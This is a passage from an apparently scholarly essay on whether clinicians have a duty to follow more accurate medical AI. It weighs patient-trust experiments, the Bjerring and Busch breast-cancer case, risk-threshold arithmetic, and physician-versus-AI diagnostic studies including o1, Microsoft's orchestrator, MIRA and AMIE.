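Mainz's claim about what people care about can be tested. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that an AI would diagnose from a photograph. Participants repeatedly chose between two visits whose features varied at random.

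| Feature of the visit | Increase in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist (compared with worse than a general practitioner) | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist (same comparison) | 24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner (same comparison) | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | 18.4 |
| Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known US medical centre | 11.1 |
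| Certification by the local hospital | 7.8 |

The AI's performance had the largest effect, as Mainz would expect. But much of that effect came from participants avoiding an AI that was worse than a general practitioner. Improving the AI from a general practitioner's level to better than a specialist added only 13.4 points, less than the presence of a clinician did. Participants may have wanted the clinician's goodwill, or only someone to catch the AI's mistakes. The results for approval and certification suggest that institutions can also earn patients' confidence, although participants may have treated approval and certification as further evidence of accuracy.

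### Mary's 92% risk

Bjerring and Busch think that relying on opaque AI conflicts with an ideal of patient-centred medicine, that doctors should share information with patients so that both can take part in decisions. They also identify a second ideal, that doctors should treat patients as people whose values and circumstances matter. Opaque AI need not conflict with this one, since a doctor can still discuss a patient's values and look for another treatment if the AI's recommendation conflicts with them.

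Bjerring and Busch imagine a neural network that estimates women's risk of an aggressive breast cancer. It was trained on the records of millions of patients, uses hundreds of variables, and is far more accurate than any human expert, but nobody can explain the correlations behind its estimates. A doctor examines a patient called Mary, enters the findings, and gets a risk of 92%. The doctor honours the duty to follow the network and tells Mary the result. When she asks why her risk is so high, the doctor can only cite the network's past accuracy. Bjerring and Busch conclude that Mary cannot make an informed decision, so a doctor who honours the duty defeats the purpose of shared decision-making.

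Mary might be asking whether she should believe the figure, and the doctor can help her with that. If the network is well calibrated, about 92 in 100 women who receive this estimate go on to develop the cancer. But she might also be asking what is causing her risk, because knowing the cause could suggest a way to reduce it. If the cause were a hormone, for example, a drug that blocked it might help. The doctor can't tell her the cause, so she may miss an option that an explanation would have revealed.

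Rejecting the network's estimate would not give her that explanation either. Suppose the doctor would have put Mary's risk at 15% from her age and family history. The doctor could explain this figure fully, but Mary would be basing her decision on a figure that is probably much too low. It seems better to tell her the network's estimate, how often such estimates have been right, and that nobody can explain this one. This falls short of the "shared mind" that advocates of patient-centred medicine hope for, but it leaves Mary better informed than the doctor's figure would.

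Mary has a stronger complaint in Bjerring and Busch's second version of the case, in which the network ranks treatments by their chance of success. It ranks removing both breasts far above the treatment Mary wants. The doctor can describe the side effects of each but can't say why the one Mary wants scored so badly. As with the pneumonia patients who had asthma, the score may only reflect which patients received that treatment, perhaps women who were too ill for surgery. Mary could reasonably ask for evidence from a trial before giving up the treatment she wants.

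*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant to argue that patients should be "fellow workers" in interpreting an AI's output, as well as stating their preferences and giving consent. For example, a patient might mention a biopsy at another hospital that is missing from her records, and the doctor could enter the result and see whether the AI's estimate changed. They would be deliberating together about whether the estimate applies to her, even though neither could inspect the AI's reasoning.

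### London's comparison with unexplained treatments

Alex London compares AI systems with unexplained drugs such as lithium, and with aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. If a patient can make an informed choice to take lithium, it is hard to see why Mary can't make one about her 92% risk.

Bjerring and Busch answer that when a doctor can't explain a test or treatment, somebody else usually can. A specialist could explain a new blood test, for example, but no specialist can explain an opaque network. They accept that nobody understands how some drugs work, but say the doctor can still tell the patient who took part in the trials, how researchers tested the drug and how large the effect was. The doctor may have nothing similar to tell the patient about the network, because it may have combined its variables into features that make no sense to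 anyone. They give the example of a feature that mixes education, distance to work, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy.

But, as with the bleed detector, a hospital can record how often a network is right, and for which patients, even if it can't explain the network. Bjerring and Busch assume that Mary's network has been shown to be more accurate, so somebody must have a record of its results to show her.

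They are right that one difference remains. A doctor who prescribes lithium can tell the patient which symptoms led to the prescription, but nobody can tell Mary which facts about her led to the figure of 92%, so she can't point out if one of them is wrong or out of date. London's comparison shows that patients can choose sensibly without knowing how a treatment works, but it is weaker evidence that they lose nothing by not knowing why a verdict applies to them.

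### Why the verdict does not settle the treatment

A patient who fully accepts an AI's assessment still has to decide what to do. Suppose a well-calibrated AI estimates a 20% risk of a disease, and a treatment prevents all the harm of the disease but has side effects. Of 100 patients with this estimate, about 20 have the disease, so treating everyone would mean about 80 needless treatments and treating no one would leave about 20 people with the disease untreated.

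Suppose one patient thinks missing the disease would be ten times as bad as a needless treatment, and another thinks it would be only twice as bad. In the table, each needless treatment counts as 1 unit of harm.

| How bad is a missed case? | Harm if all 100 have treatment | Harm if none do | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as bad as needless treatment | 80 | 200 | Treat |
| Twice as bad as needless treatment | 80 | 40 | Do not treat |

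More generally, let *p* be the risk of disease and *r* the number of times worse a missed case is than a needless treatment. Treatment is the better choice when *p* × *r* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when

*p* > 1 ÷ (1 + *r*)

A patient who considers a missed case ten times as bad as unnecessary treatment should accept treatment if the risk of having the condition is above 1/11, or about 9%. For a patient who considers a missed case twice as bad, the threshold is 1/3, or about 33%. If the AI estimates the risk at 20%, both patients can believe it, but the first should accept treatment and the second should decline it.

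A duty to follow the AI's verdict leaves the patient's choice of treatment open, but a duty to follow its treatment recommendations would not if the system recommended treatment to everyone above some fixed risk. Whoever set that threshold would have decided for every patient how bad a missed case is.

A disagreement between the doctor and the AI matters to a patient's decision only when the patient's threshold lies between their two estimates. If the doctor puts the risk at 5% and the AI puts it at 20%, the patient with the 9% threshold needs to know which to believe, but the patient with the 33% threshold should decline treatment either way. At Mary's 92%, a patient should decline an effective treatment only if she thinks needless treatment is more than 11.5 times as bad as a missed case. It is easier to imagine a patient thinking this about the removal of both breasts than about a course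 of tablets.

### How people react when doctors follow AI

Bjerring and Busch describe a further dilemma. A doctor may believe the AI's diagnosis but expect the patient to distrust it and refuse to act on it. The doctor might then be tempted to offer a less accurate diagnosis that the patient will accept.

In the earlier example, the AI diagnosed 900 of 1,000 patients correctly and the doctor diagnosed 800 correctly. Suppose every patient would act on the doctor's diagnosis, but some would reject the AI's, whether or not it was correct. More patients would still act on a correct diagnosis if the doctor gave them the AI's, as long as fewer than one in nine rejected it. Even if more did, the doctor would have good reason to explain the AI's record before giving up on its diagnosis. A patient who found out that the doctor had offered a diagnosis the doctor thought less likely to be correct would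 have good reason to stop trusting the doctor.

Many people say they would side with the doctor over an AI. In a 2021 survey of 229 patients, *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, 66.8% said the physician's diagnosis should prevail in a disagreement and 2.6% said the AI's should, while most of the rest were undecided. Participants in the interview study *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Care* mostly agreed, though its researchers think this may change as people become more familiar with AI. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, which surveyed 524 US adults about complex cases, 62.8% had the highest trust in a physician who used only their own expertise, 26.7% preferred a physician who made a diagnosis and then consulted AI, and 7.8% preferred an AI diagnosis that a physician checked. These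 answers may reflect doubts about the AI's accuracy, so they don't show what people would want if they knew the AI was more accurate than their doctor.

Even mentioning AI can make people think slightly less of a doctor. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults advertisements for family doctors. On a five-point scale, participants rated the doctors' trustworthiness at 3.88 on average when the advertisement did not mention AI, 3.62 when it said the doctor used AI for diagnosis, and 3.66 when it said the doctor used AI only for administration. Hatherley's argument can't explain the lower score for administrative use, because software that handles paperwork does not displace anyone's medical authority.

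Patients' trust can also depend on how a doctor uses AI. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany, in which 489 and 570 participants imagined visiting an eye doctor. In the first, trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.37 out of 7 when the AI only highlighted or analysed features of the images, and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. Participants' willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly (5.62 and 5.42). The second experiment found no such loss of trust when the doctor assessed the images independently before seeing the AI's output.

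A doctor can satisfy this preference and still follow the AI by making an independent diagnosis first, then adopting the AI's if the two differ. But the experiments did not tell participants whether the doctor and the AI agreed, so they do not show how patients would feel about a doctor who deferred to the AI.

The evidence on whether patients would act on AI-supported advice is fairly reassuring. HealthExec's *Consumer acceptance of medical AI coming into focus* describes a Technical University of Munich study of 452 American volunteers. The volunteers were about as willing to follow advice from a physician and an AI together as from a physician alone, but much less willing to follow an AI alone. Neither this study nor the German experiments measured what share of real patients reject a diagnosis, so they can't show whether it is below one in nine.

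### How people react when doctors overrule AI

Patients may also lose confidence in a doctor who overrules the AI. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine having a scan for lung cancer. Each participant saw one of four sets of results. A low-risk reading (a 1–2% chance of cancer) came with a recommendation to repeat the scan in six months, and a medium-risk reading (5–15%) came with one for immediate further imaging.

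| Radiologist's reading | AI's reading | Agreement with the radiologist (out of 6) | Chose immediate imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | None | 4.57 | 37% |
| Low risk | Low risk | 4.55 | 37% |
| Medium risk | Low risk | 4.63 | 64% |
| Low risk | Medium risk | 4.01 | 52% |

Participants did not mind a radiologist who was more worried than the AI, but they agreed less with one who was less worried. They gave the radiologist's opinion somewhat more weight, since 64% chose immediate imaging when only the radiologist recommended it, compared with 52% when only the AI did. But the more worrying reading affected their choice whichever source it came from.

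Participants who usually want doctors to do everything possible agreed more strongly than others with the radiologist who recommended more testing than the AI did, while those who prefer to avoid intervention agreed less strongly. This would be expected if patients have different thresholds for action. A radiologist who correctly dismisses an AI's false alarm may therefore lose the trust of patients who would have preferred the extra test.

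Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* describes a smaller experiment, in which 135 US adults had a short online therapy session with "Dr Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. They could then ask an AI assistant for a second opinion. Participants found the doctor's recommendation more credible when the assistant agreed with it. When the assistant disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier. Both effects appeared only when participants perceived Dr Alex as more human-like.

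Cheng Chen, the study's first author, suggests that doctors mention a disagreement indirectly, by saying that one of their tools has highlighted some points worth exploring. This might protect the patient's confidence, but the patient could easily miss that the AI had reached a different conclusion. Chen's co-author Shyam Sundar suggests explaining possible reasons for the disagreement, for example that the AI was trained mostly on data from white, Western patients and this patient is neither. That explanation would help the patient decide how much weight to give the AI's opinion, if it was the doctor's real reason for doubting the AI.

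## Is the AI more accurate than this clinician, for this patient?

Bjerring and Busch stipulate that the AI is superior, and the worked example assumed that it is right about 900 patients in 1,000 while the doctor is right about 800. Real clinicians rarely have such figures for themselves. The evidence available to them is usually published research, which compares an AI with other clinicians on other patients.

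For language models, that research now strongly favours the AI. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a commentary in Nature Medicine, lists eight recent comparisons of AI with physicians on diagnosis or treatment planning. The AI scored higher in all eight, though most used written cases or simulated patients.

### Second opinions in an emergency department

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports what is probably the most realistic of these comparisons. It used the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital, as each record stood at three points in the patient's visit. OpenAI's language model o1 and two experienced physicians each listed possible diagnoses from the text. Two other physicians scored the lists and could hardly ever tell which ones the AI had written.

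The table shows for how many of the 76 patients each list contained the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 51 (67%) | 42 (55%) | 38 (50%) |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 55 (72%) | 47 (62%) | 40 (53%) |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 62 (82%) | 60 (79%) | 53 (70%) |

The AI led the better physician by nine patients at triage, when the record contained the least information, but by only two at admission. The two scorers gave the same score 54% of the time, so a two-patient lead is weak evidence that the AI was more accurate.

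These scores are also based on a list of diagnoses rather than a single diagnosis. In another experiment, on 143 published teaching cases, the model listed the correct diagnosis in 78% of cases but ranked it first in only 52%. A physician can't adopt a whole list as their diagnosis, so the second figure matters more to whether they have a duty to follow the model.

The widest gap came from five written cases about what to do next for a patient. A preview version of o1 had a median score of 89%, against 34% for physicians using conventional reference materials. A physician writing as allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, objects that this gap can't be cleanly attributed to the model's superiority. One reason is that a scoring scheme that gives points for each sensible step favours whoever writes down the most steps. The cases are also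 about decisions, so even a real gap of 55 points would not support a duty that concerns verdicts.

Brodeur and colleagues did not find a clear advantage for the model in every comparison. On six diagnostic cases that had never been public, the model scored 97% and physicians 74%, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. The model was also not significantly better than physicians at listing "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions that a doctor must consider when a patient first arrives. That result may matter more than the averages to someone who cares most about avoiding disasters.

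### Microsoft's orchestrator

In most tests of this kind, the AI gets the whole case at once. Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator starts with only a short description, and a simulated panel of physicians decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft's health work, says in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) that it was designed this way because no patient ever came to see him with "a nice summary."

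Microsoft's researchers published their results in *Science* in October 2026. They used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 records of patients admitted to a hospital from its emergency department. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) quotes the main figures.

| Cases | Orchestrator | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 journal cases | 83.2% | 36.1% |
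| 325 emergency admissions | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The physicians could use textbooks and the internet, but each worked alone, which they would not normally accept with such patients. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that specialists or teams usually handle cases this complex, and that the researchers did not compare the system with either.

Physicians without reference materials got only 22% of the journal cases right, so the orchestrator was nearly four times as accurate as they were, but only 2.3 times as accurate as physicians with books. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) announced the more than fourfold advantage that Berz mentions, for an earlier version. Consulting a colleague might have narrowed the gap further, but nobody measured by how much. The result is good evidence about a generalist who faces a baffling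 case alone, but much weaker evidence about a specialist in the disease that the patient turns out to have.

The emergency cases also have problems. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026), the researchers chose patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and left out those who went straight to intensive care. When a doctor or the AI asked for information missing from the record, software could make up a plausible answer. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 (18%). If the other records contain errors at a similar rate, the test would often mark a correct diagnosis wrong. That would lower the doctors' and the AI's scores, but not necessarily by the same amount.

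A clinician can get most of the orchestrator's accuracy without using it. OpenAI's GPT-5 with a short prompt scored 78.9% on the journal cases by itself, and using the panel raised that score by about four percentage points.

### Systems that question patients and plan treatment

Two papers in Nature in June 2026 describe systems that do more of a doctor's job. The first, MIRA, works in a simulated hospital, where it questions a patient, orders tests, makes a diagnosis and plans treatment. A second AI plays the patient, answering from a real patient's record. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports a direct comparison on 311 emergency cases. MIRA was right in 87.8% of them, four experienced specialists in 78.1%, and a mixed group of specialists and residents (doctors in specialist training) in 71.1%.

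Nature also published the referees' reports on *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the paper about MIRA. The reports concern an earlier draft, but several objections still apply to the final version. Every case involved one of eight diseases, the developers had removed patients whose diagnosis was ambiguous, and every patient had needed admission. A doctor in a real emergency department doesn't know in advance whether a patient has a single clear disease or needs admission. The referees also asked for a comparison with emergency physicians, but the doctors added for the published study came from internal medicine, radiology and cancer care.

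One referee found an example of how scoring can produce a gap between the AI and physicians. The draft reported that the AI correctly listed 94.6% of patients' existing medicines and the physicians 5.1%. But the physicians had often written "continue home meds", a common shorthand, and the scoring method counted this as listing no medicines.

The second paper is about Google's AMIE, which manages patients over several visits. An early version of the paper, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025), compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians in 100 scenarios. Actors played the patients and communicated with AMIE and the physicians by text chat. In the published results, specialists judged AMIE's first-visit plan appropriate in 95% of scenarios and the physicians' plan in 72%.

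At the second and third visits, plans from the early version of AMIE were no longer significantly more appropriate overall than the physicians' plans. AMIE still specified treatments much more precisely (94% against 67% at the first visit), but a physician typing in an unfamiliar chat window may know the right dose and not write it down. Like the management cases, these results concern decisions about care rather than diagnoses.

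All these figures probably understate what current AI can do. AMIE ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash and MIRA on GPT-4o and o1-preview, which newer models had surpassed before the papers appeared. When Google's researchers moved the components added to AMIE's original model onto a newer one, the combined system performed only slightly better than the newer model alone, because that model was already much better than the original.

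### What a written record leaves out

Before a case is written up, clinicians have already examined the patient, decided which complaints to take seriously and chosen which tests to run. Brodeur and colleagues stress that their experiments used only text, whereas clinicians also use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient is. MIRA requested examination findings that a human had already recorded. These studies therefore show who draws better conclusions from a record. A physician at the bedside may have better evidence than the record contains, or may have written a poor record. This is less of a problem for image classifiers, because a radiologist often has little besides the image.

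Patients can't always give a model the information it needs. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. When language models received the full scenarios, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever method they liked. Participants often left out important facts and did not always adopt the model's correct suggestions.

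A clinician would presumably describe a case better than a member of the public, so the loss of accuracy should be smaller. But the study shows that an AI's score on complete cases may be a poor guide to its accuracy on a badly described one. A physician who receives an AI diagnosis based on what a patient typed should check what the patient told the AI before assuming the 94.9% figure applies.

None of these comparisons shows whether patients would be healthier if clinicians followed the AI. Finding out requires trials in which patients receive different care, such as the Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, and most of these trials test clinicians and AI together.

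### Where clinicians did as well or better

AMIE's lead disappeared in a study with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment at a Boston clinic. Blinded evaluators found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's diagnoses and those of the clinicians who saw the patients, but they judged the clinicians' treatment plans more practical and more cost-effective.

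The clinicians could examine the patients, and before the appointment they received AMIE's transcript and its list of possible diagnoses. They had read this material in at least 44 visits. Equal quality could therefore mean that AMIE did remarkably well from a text chat, or that its list had improved the clinicians' diagnoses. The researchers excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and people whose main language was not English.

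AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, which is the figure news reports are most likely to repeat. Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026) explains that this counts the first seven diagnoses on the list. The final diagnosis was among the first three in 75% of cases and came first in 56%. A clinician who always adopted AMIE's first diagnosis would have been wrong in 44% of cases.

Clinicians have been more accurate than some narrower AI systems. In studies described earlier, radiologists made fewer errors than an AI that looked for clots in the lungs, and they were usually right when they disagreed with a fracture detector about children with brittle bones. Those results can't be applied to language models, but they do show that "AI" is too broad a category for claims about who is more accurate, and that a clinician needs to know about the specific system in use.

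Language models can also be poor at judging how far a new fact should change a diagnosis or plan, which matters when a clinician knows something the AI doesn't. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes a set of 750 questions that test this skill. Models that do almost perfectly on multiple-choice medical exams may still do poorly on them. Giving the AI the missing fact and asking again is a sensible way to handle a disagreement, but the second answer may deserve less confidence than the first.

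### From the average clinician to this one

Even a perfect study would usually compare the AI with a group of clinicians, and clinicians differ a great deal. Brodeur and colleagues found that 553 practitioners' estimates of the probability of disease in five cases varied much more widely than the model's. In the emergency experiment, the two physicians differed by seven patients at admission, while the AI and the better physician differed by two.

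In this version of the worked example, the doctor's accuracy varies. The AI is still right about 900 patients in 1,000, and its errors are independent of the doctor's.

| Patients the doctor gets right | Disagreements in which the AI is right | Disagreements in which the doctor is right |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 270 | 70 |
| 800 | 180 | 80 |
| 900 | 90 | 90 |
| 940 | 54 | 94 |

If they know only that the AI disagrees with them, the first two doctors should believe the AI, and the last should keep their own diagnosis, no matter how far the AI outperforms the profession as a whole. The last doctor still has a reason to look again, because they are wrong about 36% of the patients on whom the AI disagrees, compared with 6% of all patients.

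The AI's average advantage over clinicians therefore does not give every clinician an epistemic duty to follow it. The same problem arises in law, because Berz's question about negligence also concerns a machine that outperforms the average physician. Bjerring and Busch avoid this problem by assuming an AI that surpasses even the best practitioners. Hardly any of the studies above tested that assumption, because few recruited the best practitioners for the cases in question.

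### From the average patient to this one

An AI's accuracy also varies between patients. MIRA was correct in 88.9% of more than 500 cases overall, but in 98.6% of appendicitis cases and 72.4% of pneumonia cases. A physician who suspects pneumonia should not rely on the overall figure, though the doctors found pneumonia harder too.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients in the worked example are children. The AI is right about 840 of the 900 adults but only 60 of the children, so its total is still 900. The doctor is right about 80% of each group. Following the AI for adults and the doctor for children would give 920 correct verdicts, 20 more than following the AI for everyone. The AI is more accurate on average, but a clinician who relied on that average for a child would be making a mistake.

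The AI's accuracy should be compared with the clinician's within the patient's group, because both may do worse in some groups than in others. *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (Daneshjou et al., 2022) tested AI systems on 656 photographs of skin conditions. The systems were less accurate on dark skin than on light skin, and so were dermatologists who judged the photographs. A dermatologist who distrusts the AI's verdict on a patient with dark skin may be right to do so, but should also trust their own verdict less.

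Accuracy can also change when a system moves to another hospital, where patients, equipment and record-keeping differ. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) tested a system that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Among 27,697 patients in Michigan, when a patient who developed sepsis was compared with one who did not, the system gave the first a higher score 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and the developer had reported 76% to 83%. At the recommended alarm threshold, the system missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

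Nobody has shown that language models fail as badly at new sites, but the evidence comes from only a few places. The 76 emergency patients and the 100 patients who chatted with AMIE attended the same Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. MIRA's cases and Microsoft's emergency cases came from MIMIC-IV, a public database built from that hospital's records. Beth Israel is a large teaching hospital with unusually full notes. A doctor at a rural clinic has good reason to ask whether the AI would do as well with a three-line note and no scan.

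### What local validation would show

A hospital can answer part of this question by testing the AI on its own patients. To compare the AI with its clinicians on a yes-or-no diagnosis, the hospital only has to find out who was right when they disagreed. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those cases don't affect the difference in their accuracy. In the worked example, the hospital would need to follow up only 260 of the 1,000 patients.

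The clinicians would have to record their diagnosis before seeing the AI's, because otherwise the hospital would be measuring the clinicians and the AI together. For each disagreement, the hospital should also record whether the error was a missed bleed or a false alarm, since a missed bleed is worse. It would learn nothing from this method about mistakes that the clinicians and the AI share.

Suppose a doctor has read 200 scans and disagreed with the AI about 52 of them, and the AI was right about 36 of those. If the two were equally accurate, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The doctor now has good evidence that the AI is more accurate than they are, and no published study could have provided that evidence.

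Accuracy is harder to compare for smaller groups of patients. If 20 of the 200 scans were of children, the AI and the clinician might disagree on five of them, and a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur by chance more than a third of the time. Rare findings are also hard to compare. In the audit of heart scans described at the start, the AI flagged only 15 of the 1,534 scans on which the radiologist had reported no clot, so a single radiologist might need years to build up a useful record. Hospitals could pool their results, but the results would then be less specific to each hospital.

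A system's accuracy record applies only to the version that was tested. Developers now replace language models so often that a hospital could finish validating a model just as the supplier withdrew it. The new version will probably be more accurate on average, but it may not be better for the patients on whom the old one was less accurate, so the hospital would have to keep checking.

### Clinicians who do not know how accurate they are

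Most clinicians have never had their accuracy measured against an AI's, so they don't know whether it is better than they are. They may still have a duty to follow it, because not knowing their own accuracy is often a reason to favour the AI.

Suppose a department has five doctors who each see 1,000 similar patients. One doctor is right in 940 cases and the other four are right in 765 each, so the average is 800. The AI is right in 900 of each doctor's cases. Nobody knows which doctor is the most accurate.

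| Who follows the AI? | Correct verdicts out of 5,000 |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 4,000 |
| All five doctors | 4,500 |
| The four less accurate doctors | 4,540 |

The last arrangement is best, but the doctors can't adopt it until they find out which of them is the good doctor. Until then, each should follow the AI, even the good doctor, who would do better alone. If they relied on their own verdicts instead, the good doctor would make 40 more correct diagnoses and each of the others would make 135 fewer. A doctor should therefore prefer their own judgement only if they are more than 77% sure of being the good one (135 ÷ 175).

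Feeling confident is a poor reason for a clinician to be sure that they are more accurate than the AI. Meyer and colleagues (2013), in *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests*, asked 118 physicians to diagnose two easier and two harder cases. Their accuracy fell from 55.3% on the easier cases to 5.8% on the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. Physicians who could not tell that they were almost always wrong on the harder cases are unlikely to know whether an AI would be more accurate.

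Some clinicians have better grounds for thinking they are above average, such as a radiologist whose hospital has compared their reports with later surgery, or a specialist whom colleagues consult about exactly this disease. But the four less accurate doctors may each have a similarly flattering story, so the evidence should be something that would look different if the clinician were only average.

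The clinician may know just as little about how the AI performs locally. Suppose the doctor who is right about 800 patients thinks the AI will be right about either 900, as in the published studies, or 700, because something about the hospital makes it less accurate. The doctor should still expect more correct answers from following the AI, unless local failure seems at least as likely as success. After results like those from Michigan, it is sometimes reasonable to think this of an untested system. It is harder to defend once the AI has done well in several hospitals like the doctor's own, and a vague worry that every patient is different does not make failure that likely.

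## Do patients do better when clinicians can overrule the AI?

In the worked example, a doctor could do better than the more accurate AI only by being right more than half the time when they overruled it. Weighing the AI's verdict is therefore better for patients than always following it only if clinicians can tell which verdicts are wrong.

Many studies only compare clinicians who use AI with clinicians who don't. This shows whether the AI helps clinicians, but researchers must also measure how the AI does alone to learn whether clinicians improve on the AI's results.

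### The argument against human correction

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, his research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, and Neal and Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians do, whether or not the physicians use AI, in five kinds of mental work: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

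Their case rests partly on AI's success when tested alone, but they also claim that once AI is consistently better than humans at a task, a human who corrects it will probably make the results worse. Emanuel explained why to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, with the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, and so wrong about one patient in 1,000. A doctor who corrects that mistake but wrongly overrules the AI on two other patients does more harm than good.

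*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) describes two reasons to expect doctors to correct AI badly. They may reject a machine's advice even when it is known to be more accurate (algorithm aversion), and they may lose skills by relying on AI to do the work (deskilling). The essay also cites chess, where by 2017 computers alone had surpassed the best teams of humans and computers. The comparison is limited because a chess program has complete information about the board, while a medical AI may lack relevant facts, such as that the patient had an injection of contrast dye that morning.

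According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the essay makes an exception for radiology. It argues that radiologists and AI still work best together, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians in that field. So the essay does not call for the physician with the head scan to stop overruling the bleed detector.

Two of the four authors stand to gain if others accept their conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an online clinic that uses AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. This is a reason to look closely at how the four authors chose their evidence. They dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That is reasonable, but they kept their main evidence about human correction, which comes from experiments published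 before July 2023. They could answer that people's habits change more slowly than software.

### Three physicians reply

In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, says physicians have to stay in the loop and asks whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Many people wouldn't, but their reluctance is not evidence about who makes fewer mistakes. His better objection, in TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, is that many of the studies are simulations, some lack blinding, and not all of them support the essay's thesis. Emanuel answers that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that the essay is a forecast about the next four. This may answer doubts about how good AI will become, but it doesn't address whether doctors' corrections do harm in real clinics, which only trials there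 could show.

Robert Wachter, a physician, argues for combining doctors with AI in his book *A Giant Leap*. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), he concedes that AI will often outperform doctors when someone has already assembled the facts, and that doctors who intervene may sometimes get in the way. But he thinks Emanuel and Baker-Butler's essay neglects what else doctors do. He compares doctors to doormen, whom automatic doors were supposed to make redundant. Luxury buildings still employ doormen because they also take in parcels and listen to complaints. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that doctors, unlike doormen, make many deadly mistakes.

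Keeping a doctor doesn't require letting the doctor overrule the AI, though both sides treat the two as a single question. A doctor could examine patients, give them bad news and help them choose a treatment while always adopting the AI's diagnosis. Wachter's comparison is a good argument for employing such a doctor, but not for letting them replace the AI's diagnosis with their own.

Wachter also doubts that AI can get the important facts from patients. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer with a study by Zeltzer of 461 visits, in which an AI questioned each patient by online chat and recommended treatment. Physicians then saw the patients and made worse recommendations, although they had access to the AI's. This study is more relevant than most of the evidence because the patients were real. But some physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations, so they may have disagreed with them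 without knowing it. The study also compared treatment recommendations, which depend on more than getting the facts right.

Sumant Ranji, another physician, objects that better performance on a measurable task does not always make patients healthier. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where a language model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. Ranji is right to want trials that measure patients' health. But the Kenyan clinicians used the AI as an aid, so the result is at least as disappointing for AI-assisted care as for AI working alone.

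### What happens when people correct AI

The JAMA essay relies on experiments from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each tested humans alone, AI alone and the two together. At least 20 of the experiments were in medicine. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

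The table gives the average differences in Hedges' *g*, which expresses differences as a number of standard deviations so that researchers can combine results from different tasks. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Humans with AI, compared with | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Humans alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
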